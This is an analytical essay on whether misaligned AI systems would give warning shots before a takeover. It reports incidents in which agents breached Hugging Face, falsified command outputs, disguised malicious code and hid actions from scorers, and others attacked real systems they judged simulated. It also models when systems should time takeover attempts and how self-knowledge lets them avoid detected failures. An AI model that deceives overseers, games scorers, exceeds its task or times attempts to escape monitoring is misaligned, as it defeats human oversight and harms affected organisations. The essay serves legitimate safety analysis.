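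Hiding also requires accurate self-assessment. In a simulation by Barkan and colleagues, overconfident models that aimed for a deliberately low test score ended up far below it, which would have exposed them.

### How long discovery took

The table sets out the five cases. None of the records establishes what the Claude models in Anthropic's tests believed about being observed.

| System and task | What it believed | What was false | Who noticed | From act to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
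|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents: exploit a given flaw in a test program | The attack was out of scope; a scorer would read their transcripts | No scorer read them | Hugging Face; later OpenAI | Hugging Face: 2 days at most; OpenAI: 9 days | Hugging Face: about 3 days; OpenAI: 1 day |
| Claude Opus 4.7: capture the flag | At first that the target was simulated, later that it was real | That it had no internet access; in two runs, that the real company was part of the exercise | Anthropic | Unknown; under 4 months | 6 days |
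| Claude Mythos 5: capture the flag | The public registry was simulated | The registry and its users were real | The registry's automatic checks; later Anthropic | Package removed in about an hour; source identified after an unknown time, under 4 months | 6 days |
| Unreleased Claude model: capture the flag | The company was simulated, until late in the run | The company was real | The model itself; later Anthropic | Unknown; under 4 months | 6 days |
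| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI: break into a simulated network | Unknown whether the people were real; in some runs, that no permitted solution existed | A permitted solution did exist | A maintainer; AISI's security team | 3 days at most | Under a month |

Anthropic found its three incidents only because it looked for them. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

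Hugging Face noticed its attacker quickly, but when it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and was about a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's internal systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

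The nine days in the table start with the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour earlier. Around 26 May, one team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

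On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the shared software store and took it offline. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed that route, moved to a fresh copy of the store and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents built a new message board the following day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such events that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. About eight weeks passed between the first observation in May and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

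### How far can the written reasoning be trusted?

Much of the evidence about these agents' beliefs comes from the reasoning they wrote before acting. That reasoning is most credible when it contains an admission, because an agent that thinks nobody is grading its reasoning has little reason to confess falsely. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about cheating even as they worked to disguise their actions, and they seemed not to expect a scorer to read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning.

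Behaviour can also confirm a stated belief. Agents that already had the right flag kept working instead of submitting it, and some ruined their own runs with experiments to learn about the scorer. That would have been pointless unless they really expected the scorer to reject the flag.

A model's reasoning deserves less trust when it excuses what the model did. Mythos 5 may have continued because it thought it was in a simulation, or it may have concluded that it was in a simulation because that allowed it to continue. Its reasoning would look the same either way. The same doubt applies to the two runs in which Opus 4.7 decided that a real company was part of the exercise.

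The lack of a stated assumption in a transcript is even weaker evidence, because an agent can act on an assumption without writing it down, and the investigators could have missed what it did write. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no instance of Sol misleading them on purpose, but they couldn't rule it out.

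The record of actions isn't perfect either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the output of some commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all apparently in small tests. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs, but in either case a more thorough forgery would have been harder to find.

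Experiments could settle more than reading can. Investigators could put Mythos 5 back in the same situation and tell it truthfully that it has internet access.
If it stopped attacking, that would point to a misjudgement, but if it carried on, its claim to be in a simulation was probably an excuse. Reminding the model to stay within its task, without giving it any new facts, would show how often it hadn't considered the limits.

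OpenAI has done something close to the last of these. After the incident, it tested how often models attack systems outside their ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when it used the instructions and software of its commercial products. Those instructions encourage models to stay within bounds, so a reminder may have a large effect even on models that can recognize a limit without one. But the software changed too, so the reminder may not account for the whole drop. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such tests on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

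## Would the systems that overrate themselves act first?

In most of AISI's test runs, the agents took no unsanctioned action on the live internet, but people only needed to notice one exception to start an investigation. Similarly, if many misaligned systems exist, the first warning may come from the least careful of them, even if the typical system judges its chances well.

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, builds a simple model of this idea. (Leeroy Jenkins is a player in an online game who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed.) Suppose a thousand misaligned systems are secretly preparing to take over the world. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80 per cent chance of winning, and acts when that time is up. The true answer is 10 years. The estimates are right on average and follow a bell curve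 with a standard deviation of 2 years.

In titotal's simulations, about two thirds of the systems' estimates fall within two years of the true figure of ten years. But the system with the lowest estimate acts first, most often after about 3.8 years and never close to ten.

With only ten systems, the first attempt most often came at 7.5 years, and the first system to act was still almost never ready. With three systems, titotal found a decent chance that the first to act was ready. Each system has an even chance of acting too early, so the chance that none of the three does is (1/2)³, or 12.5 per cent. titotal thought an attempt four or more years early was just as likely, but the model's assumptions imply a chance of about 7 per cent.

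"Premature" here only means that the system acts before it reaches its target of an 80 per cent chance of winning. The model leaves out how the chance of winning grows with preparation, so it can't predict how often premature attempts fail. A system that needs ten years and acts after four will probably fail, but one that acts after nine might well win.

### When a well-prepared system acts first

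Developers release systems one after another, so titotal also ran a version in which new systems appear over five years. From the first systems to the last, the preparation needed falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from 3 years to 1. The earliest systems therefore make the least accurate estimates, and they also start first. In 10,000 runs, the median first attempt came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

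In a third version, developers release the systems over fifty years. The first systems need 100 years of preparation, with a standard deviation of 10, and the last need one year, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A well-prepared system now acts first, because even an early system whose estimate is three standard deviations too low plans to wait 70 years. Long before then, developers have released systems that need only one year. If the first systems need 70 years instead, one with the same error acts after 40 years, and the first attempt is premature again. titotal concludes that a prepared system acts first only if capabilities improve quickly and the early errors aren't too large.

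titotal accepts that the argument also fails if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once, but considers this extremely unlikely. Extreme caution would weaken it too. A system that waited until it was 99.999 per cent sure of winning would probably win even if it moved somewhat early. titotal replies that not every system will be so patient, and that none can wait forever, because a rival might act first or the developers might shut it down.

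In the original model, the lowest of a thousand estimates is on average 6.5 years too low, for the same reason that the best-looking of many plans tends to disappoint. A less extreme kind of caution would be for every system to allow for this error by adding 6.5 years to its estimate. The first attempt would then come at the right time on average. But a few systems that skipped this correction would be enough to bring the date forward again.

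People who misuse AI might also act too early. titotal imagines two groups that plan to seize a small country with drones. The group that believes the hype about its own system attacks first and fails. This effect is weaker than it is for misaligned systems, because there are fewer would-be dictators than there might be misaligned systems. But robbing a bank is easier than seizing a country, and many more people would like to do it, so titotal expects smaller crimes to give some warning.

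### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a closely related problem in 2016, which they called the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people who all want the best for everyone can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each acts on their own judgement, the step is taken whenever the most optimistic of them favours it. If the step is a bad idea and each of twenty people has an independent 5 per cent chance of thinking it a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

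To protect people from this curse, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that members of such a group give more weight to what the others think. In titotal's model, the curse affects the misaligned systems, which may save everyone else. Unlike the members of such a group, those systems don't necessarily want the same thing. A system that lets its rivals go first may lose everything to them, so it has less reason to defer.

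Systems that do share an aim could avoid the curse by pooling their estimates. The average of a thousand independent estimates, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, has a standard deviation of about three weeks. But the systems would have to communicate, which might expose them, and trust one another. titotal doubts that they would trust one another, because even a perfectly rational system can't be sure that the others are rational.

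### If the systems share their errors

The model's least realistic assumption is that the systems' errors are independent. A thousand systems trained on similar data may all underestimate the same obstacle.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each estimate's error has a part common to all the systems and a part of its own:

error = 2 × (√*ρ* · *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *ε*).

Here *Z* is the same for every system, *ε* differs between them, and both follow a standard bell curve. The correlation between any two systems' errors is *ρ*. The lowest of a thousand values of *ε* is typically about −3.2. The first attempt is therefore not premature only if the common part is pessimistic enough to make up for this, which requires roughly

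*Z* > 3.2 × √((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.9, *Z* has to be above about 1.07, and the chance of that is 14 per cent. The figures in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured *ρ* for estimates of this kind.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that the first attempt is not premature | Average time of the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0 | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5.4 years |
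| 0.9 | 14% | 8.0 years |
| 0.99 | 37% | 9.4 years |
| 1 | 50% | 10 years |

A thousand systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are about as likely to make no premature attempt as three independent systems. Their first attempt also comes two years early on average, compared with six and a half for a thousand independent systems, so it is better prepared and more likely to succeed. A correlation of 0.5 barely weakens titotal's conclusion, but the conclusion becomes much weaker as the correlation approaches 1. Averaging their estimates wouldn't help the systems much at such high correlations, because it removes only the part of the error they don't share.

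The few available measurements suggest that different systems' errors could be highly correlated. Kaddour and colleagues tested models from three rival developers and found that they usually made the same over-optimistic predictions about software repairs. If misaligned systems were too optimistic in the same way, people would be warned by an early attempt, and perhaps by many at once. A shared error would prevent that warning only if it made the systems too cautious.

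### Would similar systems give no warning?

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger is more pessimistic in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He thinks a warning shot is unlikely because he expects most advanced AI systems to be alike. Training a system costs far more than running it, so he expects companies to run many copies of the same one, and competitors to imitate a method that has worked rather than risk an expensive failure. If the first advanced system is misaligned and hides this during training, its copies will probably be misaligned too, and they could wait to act together until nobody can stop them.

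Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He expected developers to use similar algorithms but to adapt their systems to different tasks with different data, which could give the systems different aims. He also doubted that similar systems would cooperate easily. People are built much alike and still fail to reach agreements, and even identical systems can come into conflict if each has the goal of getting something for itself.

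Shah listed five ways people could get a warning. An AI could do something alarming while being too incompetent for anyone to say what it is aiming at. A misaligned AI could carry out a bad plan and get caught. A competent one about to be replaced could try a plan it knows will probably fail. A person could demonstrate that an AI is misaligned, or another AI could. Shah thought similarity between systems made only the last of these, a demonstration by another AI, less likely.

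Hubinger replied that it also affects the second and third. A coordinated attempt is harder to bungle, and a system has less to fear from being replaced if its replacement wants the same things. He agreed that it has little effect on whether people can demonstrate misalignment in a laboratory, but he reserved the term "warning shot" for obvious harm in the real world. Shah also counted laboratory findings if they could persuade experts. Both came to think this difference in definitions explained some of their disagreement.

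Shah later gave probabilities for several kinds of warning, assuming that capabilities grow without a sudden jump and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems could do the damage. He put the chance of a warning with minor damage at 95 per cent, of one comparable to a crime at 90 per cent and of one that causes major damage at 60 per cent. He gave only a 20 per cent chance of an AI trying and failing to take over the world. So even Shah, the more optimistic of the two, didn't expect the kind of attempt that titotal models. Another commenter pointed out that mutineers usually keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, even though their strength grows gradually.

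They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading example of a language model, and couldn't draw on incidents like those of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to each side. Agents running on the same few models didn't all behave alike, and many never joined the attack. But nearly all of the agents that had spent several hours on the shared message board joined it.

Hubinger's argument also predicts that similar systems would wait for a moment when their action can't be undone, and these agents didn't wait. But they weren't trying to seize power, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a group with long-term aims would do.

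### Are failures systematic or scattered?

Whether copies of one model would all act at once depends partly on how consistent the model's mistakes are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the error the model makes on average, and *variance* is how much its answers differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

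Suppose the right estimate of the preparation needed is again 10 years. If every copy of a model estimates 13, the squared error is 9, all of it bias, and no copy acts too early. If half the copies estimate 13 and half estimate 7, the squared error is still 9, but all of it is variance, and half the copies act three years too early. With many copies, scattered errors make a premature attempt nearly certain, while a systematic error leads to one only if it is optimistic. In the formula with *Z* and *ε*, the share of the error that comes from variance is on average 1 − *ρ*, so a share of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9.

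Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Long tasks also tend to be hard, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more scattered. On one open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

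The effect of model size varied more. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as scattered or more so, although that trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

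Taking over the world would be a very long task, so these results suggest that attempts would fail early and clumsily. They also undermine part of titotal's story, because a system that behaves so inconsistently might not keep to a secret plan for years. Its failures could still alarm people, but they would be weaker evidence of a hostile aim, and investigators who repeated the run might see completely different behaviour.

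In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objects that "incoherence" in this technical sense isn't what people ordinarily mean by the word. The measure concerns only how errors are divided, not how many there are, so a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a nearly flawless model can count as very incoherent. In the comments, one of the paper's authors accepted that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another defended the results and expected measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments would.

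*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the paper's experiments don't settle its conclusion. Comparing runs on the same question helps address the concern that long reasoning only reflects harder questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes more scattered errors. A model may instead reason longer in runs where it has already gone wrong.

For the question of who acts first, a bigger limitation is that the models answered questions and repaired software but didn't estimate their chances of success. A model's answers could vary between runs while its confidence stayed uniformly too high. The variation is also between runs of one model, so it doesn't show whether models from different developers err independently. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that models' errors in predicting their own success often aren't independent. The variation between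 copies is probably still enough to rule out perfect correlation, which makes an early attempt more likely than the bottom row of the table implies.

### Acting on a 10 per cent chance

A system can also act early and fail without having misjudged anything. Shah's third kind of warning comes from a system that knows its plan will probably fail but expects to be replaced. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that a model might make a clumsy or partial attempt to take over if it expects its developers to change its values before it is capable of succeeding.

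Suppose a misaligned system cares only about whether it eventually gets its way. If it acts today, its chance of success is *p*. If it waits a year, the chance rises to *q*, but there is a probability *r* that its developers replace it first. It does better to act today if

*p* > (1 − *r*)*q*.

Suppose *p*, the chance of success today, is 10 per cent, and *q*, the chance of success later if the system is not replaced, is 50 per cent. If the system is safe from replacement, it should wait. If it has a 90 per cent chance of being replaced, waiting gives it only a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent chance of success, so it should act today, although it will fail nine times out of ten. The two options are equal when the chance of replacement is 80 per cent. Likely replacement lowers the attempt threshold because the system has little to lose from failure when it would probably have lost everything anyway.

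Hubinger's reply about replacement fits into the same calculation. If the next system would have the same aims and a 50 per cent chance of achieving them, the old system loses nothing by being replaced and should wait, whatever *r* is. He gave several reasons to expect aims to carry over. Developers often build a new model by further training an old one, which may leave the old model's aims mostly intact, and a misaligned system that helps to build its successor could pass its aims on. Shah questioned whether misaligned aims would be so uniform. A system that is unsure of its successor's aims has some reason to gamble.

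Rival systems create the same pressure to act early as the prospect of replacement. If each of titotal's thousand systems expects another to act soon, waiting is risky for all of them, and even those with accurate estimates may act before they are ready. titotal adds that a first failed attempt could set off others, because the remaining systems would expect people to tighten security. Valuing success very highly could have a similar effect. titotal describes a flawed system that takes a million-to-one chance for this reason, but doubts that systems quite so fanatical are likely.

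Observers can't tell a gamble from a misjudgement by the failure alone. Suppose two systems each have a 10 per cent chance of success, but one believes its chance is 80 per cent while the other correctly believes it is 10 per cent. Both are equally likely to fail, so a single failure is no evidence for one explanation over the other. It does show that the system was willing to act against its overseers at the odds it believed it had, which is alarming in both cases.

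Other evidence could distinguish a system that gambles from one that overrates itself. Investigators could look for an estimate of its chances that the system wrote down before it acted, or check whether it acted soon after learning that it would be replaced. They could also put copies of the system in a replica of the setting and tell only some of them that a replacement is coming. A system that gambles should act mostly when it expects to be replaced, while one that overrates itself should act in many cases where it doesn't. Truthfully telling the copies that such attempts succeed one time in ten should stop the system that overrates itself but not the one that gambles. A system that recognizes the replica as a test could defeat these experiments by behaving well throughout.

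If a system failed because it overrated itself, a better-calibrated version with the same aims might hold back, and attempts could stop even though the danger remained. If the attempt was a sensible gamble that failed, better calibration won't prevent the next one, and developers who replace their models every few months will keep giving systems a reason to try.

Relying on failed gambles for warnings is also more dangerous than relying on the failures of overconfident systems, because more of the gambles may succeed. A system that acts after four years when it needs ten may have almost no chance of winning, but a well-calibrated system that acts on a 10 per cent chance wins one time in ten. If ten systems took such a gamble independently and people learned nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

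## Would the warnings stop before the danger does?

An agent that can tell which of its attempts would fail can avoid them. So as AI systems become more capable, people may see fewer failures, which would look like progress even if the systems' aims had not improved. Two opposite predictions have shaped this debate.

### The turn and the stumble

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted a *treacherous turn*, in which a misaligned system would cooperate while it was weak and turn against people once it was strong enough to win. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, a short reference article, gives two reasons for such a system to wait. Until it can take what it wants by force, it may gain more from trading with others than from fighting them. It also has a reason to seem friendly for as long as its operators can shut it down or change its goals.

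Bostrom imagined that the years before the turn would look reassuring. In his scenario, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a military drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame the AI's poor judgement. Smarter versions have fewer accidents, so people conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer, and they apply this conclusion to a system that could overpower them. But the accident figures measure only how often systems make mistakes, not what a system would do once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

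An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned it from the start. Bostrom also describes an AI that serves people honestly until it discovers a more extreme way to make them happy, and only then starts to hide something, like the AI in Arbital's fable about smiles. Before that point, even an investigator who could read all of the AI's reasoning would have found no hostile plan.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed in a 2015 essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He argued that if people consistently teach a system human values in many real situations, it will very probably come to hold them, because pretending is harder. Human values depend on one another and on much of human culture, so a system that pretended to hold them would have to keep a complicated set of lies consistent. Goertzel added that people who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting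 it sincerely.

Others later turned this into a prediction about warnings, called the *sordid stumble*. It holds that a system without human values will reveal that it lacks them before it becomes able to deceive people about it. This goes further than Goertzel, who argued that well-taught systems would mostly turn out fine, because it concerns the systems that don't. Both assume that deceiving people well is difficult, so a system new to it will do it badly.

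Goertzel limited his thesis to systems that reach but don't exceed human-level intelligence, and that have little computing power beyond what they need to satisfy their teachers. The second limit matters because a system with no spare capacity can't maintain a false set of values, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days looking for ways to deceive a scorer. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, the journal version of the essay, also specifies that the teaching is interactive and based on experience, but most of a language model's early training consists of predicting text.

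Richard Loosemore, whose argument partly inspired Goertzel's essay, gives another reason to expect early failures. Suppose an AI told to maximize human happiness decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, although it knows that nobody meant this. Loosemore argues that if its plans could depart so far from what it knew people meant, it should also have failed to follow simpler instructions, for example by writing a sonnet when someone asked it to put a red block on a green one. Its developers would have noticed long before it was dangerous.

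This argument is convincing for a system that is bad at turning instructions into plans. It is less convincing for one that understands its instructions perfectly but has other aims, because such a system would stack the blocks correctly as long as that was useful to it.

### Which ability arrives first?

The two predictions differ mainly about the order in which an agent gains abilities. Suppose the agent on the office network comes to want something the company doesn't want it to have, such as permanent access to the servers. It could get this secretly only if it knew that the company would object, knew what the company monitors and could hide what it did. To get it openly, the agent would have to defeat the company's attempts to stop it.

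A stumble can happen only if the agent develops an unwanted aim before it can hide that aim. In the meantime, it might create an administrator account for itself with an obvious name, which a technician would find. If the agent can hide its aim from the start, no such account appears, and the company sees nothing unusual until the agent is strong enough to act openly, which could take a long time.

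Hiding an aim may also be easier than people who expect an early stumble assume. An agent that already does its job can hide its aim by continuing to work as usual. It needs skill at lying only if someone asks the right question or puts it in a situation where behaving well means giving up something it wants. Developers can create such situations on purpose, for example by simulating an office whose staff are easy to manipulate. The agent would then have to reveal its aim or pass up what looks like an opportunity.

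Language models acquire much of the relevant knowledge from text about how people get caught, before anyone trains them to pursue a goal over a long task. Some researchers have taken the good behaviour of early chatbots as evidence against Bostrom, because those models were fairly general, let people switch them off and showed no sign of a hidden plan. Others replied that the chatbots pursued almost no long-term goals, so the situation Bostrom described hadn't yet arisen.

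The agents of 2026 pursued goals for days, and some seemed to stumble, since they misjudged who was checking their work. But they were trying to pass a test, and a system with more to lose might have waited.

The order in which a model's properties develop also affects whether deceptive systems will arise at all. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton considers four properties a model would need before it feigned good behaviour in training. Two of them are long-term goals and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. He argues that these two are very unlikely to appear in the first stage of training, and that the dangerous orders of development are unlikely in the later stages. If he is right, few systems would make a treacherous turn, and a lack of warnings would mostly be good news.

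A system could also learn to deceive people without first doing it clumsily. Suppose a company trains a program to choose news stories that readers will label "unbiased". The readers are biased, so the program learns to choose stories that look unbiased to each of them. It might find that including one blatantly slanted story makes the twenty around it seem fair. The program gets better at misleading people by getting better at its task.

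### Fewer failures without better aims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) accepts part of both predictions. He expects weaker systems to misbehave where people will catch and correct them, because these systems are worse at anticipating correction. So if misaligned systems tend to seek power, people will probably see early signs of it, such as a system lying, breaking out of a closed test environment, taking resources without permission or tampering with its own rewards. Carlsmith counts such behaviour as a warning shot even when developers deliberately provoke it in a controlled environment.

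He would rather see these warnings early, when the failures are easier to contain and researchers have more time to respond. But he notes that only a fairly sophisticated system could show the most worrying behaviour, which is acting well in tests while planning to seek power after release. Such a system has to understand itself, the people around it and the difference between a test and real use. By this standard, GPT-3's false statements weren't a warning. The most informative failures therefore can't come very early, and they may stop soon after they become possible.

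Carlsmith expects the warnings to stop because more capable systems, whether well-meaning or misaligned, are better at predicting what people want to see and which attempts to gain power people would detect. Visible misbehaviour would therefore decline even if developers had made no progress on the systems' aims, and people might conclude that they had solved the problem or that a lack of intelligence had been its only cause.

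Training can produce the same false impression. Penalizing a system for lying may teach it not to lie, or it may only teach it to avoid lies that developers would detect. Carlsmith points out that the training itself may give the system information about which lies developers can detect. If a company retrained its office agent after every alarm, it could end up with an agent that has learned what sets off the alarms.

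The blog Cold Takes describes a scenario in which AI companies look for harmful or evasive responses, penalize them and find that they become much rarer. Some people celebrate and say that the market takes care of safety because unsafe products don't sell. The blog's author disagrees, because the companies have only trained for behaviour that is safer as far as anyone can tell.

In a footnote, Carlsmith considers the possibility of hardly any visible failures. To understand why an administrator's password is valuable, an agent needs some knowledge of who controls what on the network. It could use much the same knowledge to work out who might notice if it used the password. If AI systems become aware of the benefits of power and the risk of getting caught at the same time, the period of open misbehaviour could be "quite short, or even non-existent", even if AI capabilities in general improved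 gradually.

An agent in a new environment probably won't gain both kinds of awareness at exactly the same time, because it can know in advance that a password is valuable but has to learn the local administrator's habits. But it can avoid getting caught without knowing which folder the administrator watches. If it notices that it doesn't know, it can leave all the folders alone, though it then also passes up the ones nobody watches.

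### Would a superintelligence give any warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Carlsmith. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots". They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second.

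This claim is close to true by definition, because most people would take such a mistake as proof that the system wasn't a superintelligence. It therefore leaves open how many weaker systems would fail visibly first. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe" to the broader question of whether any would. They can imagine a careful international project in which an AI becomes smarter than its engineers expected and very nearly escapes. In today's conditions, they expect any clear AI disaster to come from a much dumber system than the ones they fear most.

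They also doubt that harm grows in proportion to intelligence. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as an animal a tenth of the way to being human doesn't get a tenth of the way to the moon. There may be no level at which a system is capable enough to do something clearly alarming but still too weak to be dangerous.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, answered a similar objection in 2020 in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. His interviewer suggested that a truly superintelligent AI would know not to give any warning. Garfinkel replied that people would have seen less competent deception long before then, if progress was gradual and companies were already using large numbers of AI systems throughout the economy. He put the chance of a very large sudden jump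 in capability at below 10 per cent, but called that number somewhat made up.

Garfinkel's example of low-level deception is a simulated robot hand that learned during training to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be touching the object. People noticed, which supports his argument. But the system controlling the hand didn't understand that it was deceiving anyone, and had no reason to stop when someone might look from another angle. A system that understood the trick might use it only when there was a single camera.

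He also expected people to learn by trial and error, testing safety techniques on crude systems and adjusting them as the systems improved. That would work best if failures continued to occur at each level of capability. Carlsmith worried that failures would become rarer at the levels where developers most needed to know whether their techniques still worked.

### The odds that a warning comes first

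A simple calculation helps separate the effects of capability and self-knowledge. Suppose one misaligned system gets a long series of opportunities to do something seriously harmful, such as escaping its developers' control. It could succeed at a share *f* of them and would fail at the rest. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of opportunities it acts on among those where it could succeed. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share it acts on among those where it would fail. People notice each failed attempt with probability *d*.

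At any one opportunity, the chance of a success is *f* · TPR, and the chance of a noticed failure is *d*(1 − *f*) · FPR. Otherwise the system either holds back or fails without anyone noticing, and the next opportunity comes along. If *W* is the probability that a noticed failure comes before a success, then

*W* = *d*(1 − *f*)FPR + [1 − *d*(1 − *f*)FPR − *f* · TPR] · *W*.

The first term covers a noticed failure at this opportunity. The second covers the case in which nothing decisive happens and the system starts again from the same position. Solving for *W* gives

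*W* = *d*(1 − *f*)FPR / [*d*(1 − *f*)FPR + *f* · TPR],

so the odds of a warning first are *d*(1 − *f*)FPR : *f* · TPR.

A system with no self-knowledge acts equally often on both kinds of opportunity, so TPR and FPR cancel out. With *f* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, the odds that a warning comes first are then 0.45 to 0.1, which is a probability of 82 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for systems with different strengths and degrees of self-knowledge, always with *d* = 0.5. The values are invented for illustration.

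| Share of opportunities it could exploit (*f*) | No self-knowledge | Moderate (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) | Good (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 99% | 85% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 93% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 53% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 0.6% |

Reading down a column shows the effect of capability, and reading across a row shows the effect of self-knowledge. Self-knowledge can matter as much as capability. A weak system that can exploit only one opportunity in a hundred, but can tell reliably which ones, gives a warning first 35 per cent of the time. A system that can exploit half of its opportunities, but cannot tell which ones, gives a warning first 33 per cent of the time. Someone who judged the danger from general capability alone would expect far more warning from the weak system than it would give.

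The top row gives Garfinkel some support. A system that can hardly ever succeed will usually be caught before it does, even if it judges its chances well. But a system with good self-knowledge will also act very rarely when its chances are this low. At *f* = 0.001, it has a noticed failure at about one opportunity in 200, compared with one in two for a system that tries everything. If a successor replaces it after 100 opportunities, there is about a 60 per cent chance that nobody will have noticed a failure. Running many copies makes a noticed failure more likely, because they meet more opportunities while *f* is still small.

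One warning may not be enough to persuade people. The chance of at least *k* noticed failures before the first success is *W* to the power *k*. At *f* = 0.1, the chance of at least three such warnings is 55 per cent for the system with no self-knowledge, 15 per cent for the one with moderate self-knowledge, and about one in 10,000 for the one with good self-knowledge.

### When caution removes the warnings

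A system's TPR and FPR depend on its attempt threshold as well as its discrimination. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. If the system's estimates are no better than chance, the two rates fall in the same proportion, so *W* doesn't change. The system waits longer before it acts, but its first noticeable act is just as likely to be a failure.

Caution reduces the chance that a warning comes first by a larger proportion when the system's estimates are good. Suppose its estimates for the opportunities it could exploit and for those it couldn't follow two bell curves of the same width, with *f* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5 as before. Some recent models scored an AUROC of about 0.61 when predicting their own success. With that score, a system that acts on half of the opportunities it could exploit gives a warning first 76 per cent of the time. If it becomes so cautious that it acts on only a tenth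 of them, the figure falls to 68 per cent. With an AUROC of 0.95, the same increase in caution lowers the figure from 8 per cent to below 1 per cent.

On these assumptions, systems that rank their chances of success as poorly as today's models do would usually have their first visible failure while their opportunities for serious harm were still rare. But researchers measured those AUROCs on questions and programming tasks, not on attempts to escape control, and the figure for such attempts could be higher or lower.

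Better monitoring does little to make a warning come first when a system has good self-knowledge. If people noticed every failure (*d* = 1), the chance that a warning comes first at *f* = 0.1 would rise from 82 to 90 per cent for a system with no self-knowledge and from 53 to 69 per cent for one with moderate self-knowledge. For one with good self-knowledge, it would rise only from 5 to 9 per cent, because monitors can't detect attempts that the system never makes.

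The same figures show how a developer could misread its own record, mistaking better self-knowledge for better aims. Suppose a new version of a system moves from moderate to good self-knowledge while *f* stays at 0.1 and *d* at 0.5. The chance of a noticed failure at each opportunity falls by 95 per cent, from 9 per cent to 0.45 per cent, but the chance of a success rises from 8 to 9 per cent. If the developer had instead improved the system's aims, so that it acted on only a twentieth as many opportunities of each kind, the chances of a noticed failure and of a success would both have fallen by 95 per cent.

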